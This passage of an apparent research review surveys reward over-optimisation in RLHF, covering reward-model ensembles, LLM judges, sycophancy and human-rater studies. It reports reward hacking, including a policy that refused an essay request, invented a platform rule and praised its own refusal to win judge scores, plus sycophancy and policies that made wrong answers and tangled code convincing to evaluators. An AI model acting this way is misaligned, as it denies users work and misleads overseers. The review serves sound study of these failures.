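Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

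With best-of-12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward models on average, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Over this range (a KL divergence of up to about 8.4 nats), the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels. PPO moved the policy much further, and even the cautious rules then needed a KL penalty to stop over-optimisation. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered the gold score significantly.

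Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic, because reward models built from one pretrained model may share its mistakes. To measure this, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build ensembles whose members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. People labelled the training data for dialogue and one of the two summarisation tasks. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a prompted general-purpose language model.

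The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but two with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. On summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. Reinforcement learning still led to over-optimisation with many of the single reward models and fine-tuning ensembles. Measured with the larger reward model, pretraining ensembles avoided over-optimisation except at the smallest size, but the general-purpose judge's ratings showed more of it.

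No ensemble removed the mistakes that all its members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries got shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble represents uncertainty well for borderline answers, but that its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

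Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, the policy trained on their average score approaches the one trained on the true reward as the ensemble grows. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty of weight β, an answer that every model overrates by s becomes exp(s/β) times too likely relative to correctly scored answers. With s = 2 and β = 0.5, that is a factor of about 55. Using the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help, because the lowest score contains the same error.

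The arbitrary constants in learned rewards can also distort an ensemble's output. If one member happens to score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, the worst-case rule may just use that member's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

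Ensembles are meant to make better use of existing comparisons, while iterated RLHF collects new ones, as Christiano and colleagues did. The trained policy generates answers, raters compare them, and a new reward model learns from the results before the policy trains again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested three design choices:

- **Data.** The new reward model can learn from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of them that keeps the total constant.
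- **Reward.** The policy can train against the latest reward model, an ensemble of all the models so far, or a single model whose weights are the average of theirs.
- **Starting point.** Each round can restart from the original fine-tuned policy, continue from the latest policy, or start from a weighted average of the latest policy and the point where its training began.

The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each of the four rounds collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all results are averages over eight random seeds.

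After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, every way of combining the data prevented this collapse, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still left some over-optimisation.

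Pooling probably helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model has four times as many comparisons as the first-round model. That model had only about half as many as proxy reward models needed in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Fresh answers also help by themselves, because a reward model that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model. A single round with 4,000 comparisons would help separate the two effects.

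Combining old and new reward models brought little benefit at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, ensembles came close to pooling the data.

The choice of starting point mattered most. Restarting from the original policy was the safest option, though it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the weights steadily improved the mean result but did not rescue the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues partly blame falling entropy, because after long optimisation a policy's answers vary so little that a better reward model has few good ones to reinforce.

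### Updating the reward model without new labels

Some researchers try to adapt the reward model without collecting any more human comparisons. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere must be more accurate in some places than in others. Ordinary training makes it accurate on the starting policy's answers. Once the policy has moved, they retrain the reward model on the same comparisons but give each pair of answers A and B the weight

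w = [π(A)/π₀(A)] · [π(B)/π₀(B)]

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write A and three times as likely to write B, the comparison between A and B counts six times. With unlimited data, the weighted reward model is as accurate on the current policy's answers as a model of its size can be. The KL penalty is then measured from the current policy, since the reward model should now be reliable on that policy's answers.

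On summaries by a 1-billion-parameter policy, two such retrainings raised the win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. These figures are averages over three seeds, judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Gains on short chatbot answers were only about 3 percentage points.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The weights can be extremely large for long answers, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷, into 1.04, so the comparisons count almost equally. In a test with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Stronger weights, with powers up to 0.03, brought no further improvement. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would show how much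 of the remaining gain comes simply from having a newly trained reward model.

Reweighting the original comparisons also can't show what people think of a kind of answer that the policy now writes if none of those comparisons include it.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, connect the reward model to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing text. A small added component reads these states and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After each policy update, the system takes several answers to a prompt, labels the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected, and trains the added component and the scoring layer on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so updating it takes little compute.

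This raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark judged by a language model, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%, and replacing the states with random noise gave 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

These labels come from the reward model's own scores, so an answer it badly overrates is labelled as preferred, and training reinforces the mistake. The higher accuracy suggests this did not harm its judgment of ordinary answers, but its judgment of heavily optimised answers matters most. Huang and colleagues rely mainly on benchmark win rates and do not track a gold score as the policy moves away from its starting point, so their results don't show whether the method delays the peak or only raises the score at one point.

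### Reward models that write out a verdict

Generative reward models judge answers by writing text. Raychev and colleagues used them to judge stories, and found that judges that wrote only a verdict usually produced better policies than judges that reasoned first, although the latter were more accurate. The policies learned through a form of DPO that uses fresh pairs of stories written by the current policy. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the system dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out.

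The table shows how far the answer-only judge's policy led at its peak, in Elo points awarded by the gold model. Negative numbers mean the reasoning judge did better.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
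| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Only five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the comparisons between finished stories, not how much retraining the models would change the results.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run, a policy trained by a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by the same model without fine-tuning had a lower peak but scored 542 at that step.

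Training the judge for longer could also make it a worse source of reward. As one reasoning judge trained, its agreement with the gold model on fixed pairs rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but an earlier version with 79.2% agreement trained a better policy than the final version did. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

Raychev and colleagues warn that all of these results depend on their gold model, which gives verdicts without reasoning and, like the judges and policies, is a Qwen3 model. They suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when they evaluate unfamiliar stories. If the gold model and the answer-only judges share such preferences, part of the answer-only judges' lead may come from resembling the gold model rather than from judging better.

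### When the gold model reasons too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned judges on its scores, then used the judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, while others learned only from whether their scores matched the gold model's.

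| Judge | Agreement with gold on fixed answers (maximum 100) | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gold | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gold | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Falls |

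Agreement on fixed answers is again a poor predictor of which judge is the better source of reward. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold model's reasoning had lower agreement than either 14-billion-parameter judge, but the policies trained with it reached much higher gold scores. In both studies, the judges that did best were those that reached a verdict in the way most similar to the gold model's. That could explain why the studies' findings on reasoning differ, although their tasks and training methods also differ.

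Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the most successful policies and found that it earned high gold scores with the same trick throughout, rather than with good answers. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, for example, the policy refused, claimed that a platform rule forbade essays, wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, and added a note praising the refusal. It then invented the text of the rule. The gold model gave such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch them. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the policy beat the baseline model on about 90% of creative writing prompts.

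The policy had learned to exploit both the proxy score and the gold score, so both kept rising, which would count as success by the usual measure. A gold score that never falls is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works unless someone also reads the answers.

### How far static accuracy is a guide

A judge's accuracy on fixed data may still be useful. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems using rewards from language-model judges that could not see the correct answers. Wang then graded the policies against an answer key, so no policy could score well by fooling the final evaluator. Wang measured each judge's accuracy as the probability that it scores a correct solution above an incorrect one.

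Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, more accurate judges ended up accepting fewer wrong solutions, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of wrong solutions accepted rose from 16% to 47% with a judge whose accuracy was 0.885, and from 45% to 99% with a judge whose accuracy was 0.740. With the less accurate judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%.

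The better judge prevented this damage but did not improve the policy, whose accuracy started and ended at 33%. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points on new problems. Training on the answer key raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, so only the larger policy's results are clear evidence against the judges. Across model families, a judge's accuracy was also only loosely related to the share of wrong solutions it ended up accepting. Two judges with accuracies of 0.702 and 0.697 ended up accepting 99% and 91% of them.

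Accuracy may have been informative here partly because Wang measured it on the starting policies' own solutions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted training results far better than accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2, which correlated negatively with those results. A benchmark closer to the intended use can do somewhat better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and its rankings had correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.14 for two rival benchmarks.

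Checking a judge's reasons may help more. In *R-Align* (2026), verdict accuracy predicted training results only weakly, but a score based on both the verdict and the judge's rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark. This makes sense if some judges reach correct verdicts through features, such as length, that stop tracking quality once a policy exploits them.

Developers could also compare candidate reward models by briefly training a policy with each. These short runs would catch early failures but could miss late ones. For example, the policies that learned to cite invented rules improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply.

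## Studies with human raters

People misjudge answers and disagree about which is better. Studies with human raters can measure both problems, but experiments with a gold model cannot.

### Raters' preferences after RLHF

InstructGPT is the classic early result. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and had them compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

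Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that margin. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced it. So the policy probably learned more than the tastes of a few dozen people, although both groups came from the same vendors. InstructGPT also made up information less often on tasks that called for using only the supplied text, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3.

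A month later, Anthropic published a similar project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse one in training.

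These two goals conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because refusing a request counts as good in one dataset and bad in the other. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. Crowdworkers preferred the final policy's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues treat this figure with caution because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks.

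Later human comparisons also favour RLHF, by varying margins. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), annotators preferred the RLHF model on 44% of a set of helpfulness prompts and the supervised model on 30%. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes significant gains from the RLHF stage, especially in human preferences. Replacing the previous set of text prompts with a new one also raised overall satisfaction by 1.3% to 2.0% across regions.

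Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a far larger evaluation, with 23,404 participants in the US and UK and 28 models. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compared the models on five questions. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of verdicts on the overall winner, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Few of these conversations may have tested safety, or people may have been unable to tell which model was safer. Either way, comparisons from ordinary chats seem to provide much less information about safety than about general appeal. The study compares finished models, so it can't isolate what RLHF contributed to any of them.

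### Agreeable falsehoods

Raters may reward an answer for agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

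Sharma and colleagues used 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data to test whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then used a regression to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, and people also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

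No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify small effects. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a feature that raises the chance from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 points of reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer with that feature by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and used them to test the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. The reward model had learned from a mix of human and AI judgments. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the persuasive answers, because they were the best of 4,096 samples and the corrections gave no explanation. When the truthful answer explained why the user was wrong, the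 reward model usually scored it higher, but still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on users' work became more biased, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made a different starting policy repeat users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

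In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every model with further training. Since that further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, human preferences are unlikely to explain the tendency fully.

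In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did often said that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A reward learned from such choices would reinforce a policy for making people feel understood, whether or not it helped them.

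The effects on users are less clear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, the other as unreasonable and unjustified. This design compares approval with disapproval, so it can't separate the harm of flattery from the benefit of criticism. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. Sycophantic advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, but the effect was weaker when the advice was more sycophantic. Users seemed to allow for the average amount of flattery and still learn something from the advice.

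### Approval without correctness

More worryingly, RLHF may teach a policy to make wrong answers convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about fifteen minutes just to read the passage. In the second task, the policy wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run it and write their own tests.

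For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. They sampled 250 questions per dataset and compared the policies before and after PPO.

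| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column shows the false-positive rate on questions that both policies got wrong. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they did not become lazier.

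The trained reading policy invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

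*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code behind these results, which had seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The policy for the reading task saw only a short opening section of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from that section. The reward model saw none of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach the policy little except how to sound right. After training, the policy picked the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

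Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, and the older model and lack of reasoning help explain the earlier fall in accuracy.

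They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the prompts, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since busy raters don't read long documents either. That is a fair reason for the reward model not to see the story, but a much weaker one for the policy, since a developer would normally give the policy whatever it needs to answer.

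The original human measurements are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a policy trained this way, but they are weak evidence about how often a well-built RLHF system would produce such a policy.

### When raters disagree

All of these studies reduce many people's judgments to a single score. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the separate group 77.3% of the time. Apple's graders differed on about 20–30% of the preference data. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Many projects don't check how often their raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers gave no agreement figures in their methods.

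Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 72.6% means each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 75%. The 75% figure matches the noise that Coste and colleagues added by flipping 25% of a gold model's labels, so the noise in their experiments was not unrealistically high.

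Some disagreement between raters may not reflect any stable preference. Raters asked to compare two routine greetings, for example, may have no opinion. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between two texts, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen text for the other one before asking about the choice. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale.

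Wu also trained reward models on corrupted preferences. With half of the labels swapped, best-of-n did no better than choosing at random, as expected, since the labels no longer contained any information about preferences. But the reward model's scores still rose steadily with n, so a developer watching only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

Other disagreements reflect real differences between groups of raters. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

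A single reward model can't separate real disagreement from random error. If 70% of people always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer answer B, the data look the same as if everyone chose A 70% of the time. In both cases the Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The table shows the best policy at different strengths of the KL penalty, assuming the starting policy gives each answer half of the time.

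| β | Majority's answer | Minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split in the population. With a weaker penalty, the minority's preferred answer almost disappears, even though the reward model fits the data perfectly. More comparisons from the same population would not change this.

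The result would also be the same if the 70% only slightly preferred A and the 30% found it offensive. Bai and colleagues asked people how strongly they felt, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

A reward model could serve both groups if the prompt revealed which group the user belonged to. The prompt's language is one clue. In a public dataset of about 136,000 votes, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that preferences between models differ among people who write in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Age usually isn't visible in a prompt, so a reward model would have to infer it, get it from the user, or do without it.

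### Generalisation and diversity

By the same arithmetic as for the minority's answer, RLHF should also make a policy's outputs less varied. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), comparing supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less diverse. The measurements were automatic, so they don't show whether people would notice or mind the lost variety.

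RLHF's advantage in generalisation may depend on the supervised model's training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorisation in supervised fine-tuning to prompts that never vary. With more diverse prompts and worked reasoning, supervised models matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can generalise better when it uses a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget for generating answers. Both papers study reinforcement learning in general, so they don't directly contradict Kirk and colleagues, but they suggest that the choice of training situations matters at least as much as the algorithm.

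The loss of diversity also has more than one cause. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity: variety in the next token and variety among whole outputs. Some of the loss may be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more varied outputs than ordinary RLHF, with similar reward-model scores for some of the models tested. GPT-4 also preferred the resulting answers, though no human raters confirmed this.

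### Tractable problems and fundamental limits

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF's difficulties into tractable problems, which developers could address by doing RLHF better, and fundamental limits, which they could fully overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft.

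"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes unrepresentative raters, careless mistakes and missing information as tractable problems. It classes three others as fundamental: hard tasks are difficult to judge, people can be misled, and the quality of feedback trades off against its cost. To illustrate the difficulty of judging hard tasks, it cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

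Later evidence supports part of their view on representative raters. About half of the InstructGPT contractors were aged 25–34, and Petrova and colleagues' work suggests that age affects preferences more than politics or ethnicity does. Their study also shows that it is feasible to recruit thousands of people across 22 demographic groups. But a perfectly representative sample would still produce the table above, in which the minority's answer nearly disappears. A developer can use such a sample to estimate how many people hold each preference, but someone still has to decide how much weight each preference gets.

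Raters' careless mistakes may be harder to fix than they sound. Higher pay and more time should reduce lapses of attention, but they would not give raters a preference between answers they are indifferent to.

The experiments on misled evaluators fit both classes. Chandna and colleagues removed the problem in one setting by supplying missing information, as should be possible if the problem is tractable. However, the stories contained the answers, so an honest policy could easily earn reward. When neither the raters nor the reward model can check an answer, the policy still has an incentive to sound right. Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive exists and has affected deployed systems trained on users' feedback. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

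### AI help for raters

Giving raters AI assistance is one response to the limits of human judgment. Wen and colleagues list several forms: breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, writing critiques, and having two models debate the answer. All of them rely on the hope that people can check a specific claim more easily than they can find a flaw unaided. For example, a rater who would overlook a missing edge case in a program can run a test that exposes it.

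This hope is plausible for code, and some evidence supports it elsewhere. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debates between more persuasive language models led judges to more truthful answers about stories from the QuALITY dataset. But Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help. A critic trained to win people's approval could also learn to write convincing but false criticisms.

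Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers automatically, using a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of method had identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but the classifier did little better than chance on their own policies. This may be because the policies did not internally represent their wrong answers as wrong, which left the classifier nothing to detect.

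Some developers replace raters instead of helping them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human labels only for helpfulness and had a language model judge harmlessness according to written principles. This saves human effort, but AI judges have their own weaknesses. Wu gave 15 language models the same kind of swapped choices as the human participants. The models almost always detected the swap when their earlier reasoning was still in view but missed more than half of the swaps when it wasn't, which suggests that they were matching text rather than checking a stable preference. Explicit social pressure made nearly all of them accept the swap.

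AI can also help with the simpler task of checking that people are making an effort. Petrova and colleagues used a small language model to detect one-word messages and pasted text, warn participants, and remove them after three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% were removed. Raters may also secretly use a chatbot to do their work, as Casper and colleagues warn, and this is harder to police.

Better human judgments improve the policy only if the reward model can learn what made them better. One of the reward models in the reading experiment was trained on evaluations from the debate study. The judges in that study had several sources of information about whether an argument was correct, but the reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument. It could therefore imitate the judges' verdicts only by learning which arguments sounded true.

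## Regret-based training in mazes and games

The minimax regret guarantee assumes exact regret and training that reaches an equilibrium. In practice, researchers approximate both and have tested the resulting algorithms mostly in small mazes and games.

### PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

PAIRED (2020) trains the teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher places the walls, start and goal of a maze one at a time. Its reward is the gap between the antagonist's return and the student's. The teacher receives this reward only after both have played the finished maze, so it gives little indication of which walls mattered. The teacher can also widen the gap without building anything useful. In car-racing experiments, Jiang found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

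Prioritised level replay (2021) needs no trained teacher. In some rounds, the student plays new, randomly generated levels, and the system scores how promising they are and adds the highest-scoring ones to a buffer. In others, the student replays levels from the buffer and the system updates their scores. The level with the k-th highest score gets a replay weight of (1/k)^(1/β). With β = 1, the top level gets twice the weight of the second, and with β = 0.1, which Jiang used, it gets 1,024 times as much. A smaller share of the replay probability goes to levels the student has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

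Jiang tested replay on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Replay significantly narrowed the gap between training and test scores on seven games, and on ten when combined with a method that alters the game's images during training. A later version, robust level replay, updates the student only on replayed levels and only scores new ones. In car racing, it selected the hardest of the random tracks, which looked more like real circuits than typical random tracks did.

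ACCEL (2022) adds editing to level replay. After the student trains on a replayed level, the system makes small random changes, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high. Jiang applied this method to grids with lava, mazes, and terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. Repeated editing turned very simple levels into complex ones, although the algorithm did not directly reward complexity.

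PAIRED's approach of training a teacher to build levels has held up worst. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compared methods on eight hand-designed mazes. A trained teacher that built the whole maze before the student started did much worse than every other method, including domain randomisation. Newer systems still use replay and editing, though they often score levels differently.

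### Faulty estimates of regret

Replay and ACCEL depend on a score that approximates regret, such as the maximum Monte Carlo estimate described earlier. Another common score is positive value loss, which averages how much better the student did than its value function predicted, counting every shortfall as zero.

Rutherford and colleagues checked both scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which robots steer towards a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's score with its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly positively with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the student had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones.

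On solvable pass-or-fail levels, true regret falls as the success rate rises, so the Maximum Monte Carlo score, if anything, tended to rise slightly as true regret fell. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well.

Their alternative, sampling for learnability, works as follows with its default settings:

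1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the student on each to estimate its success rate.
2. Store the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train the student for 50 updates, drawing half of the levels from this store and generating the other half at random.
4. Discard the store and start again.

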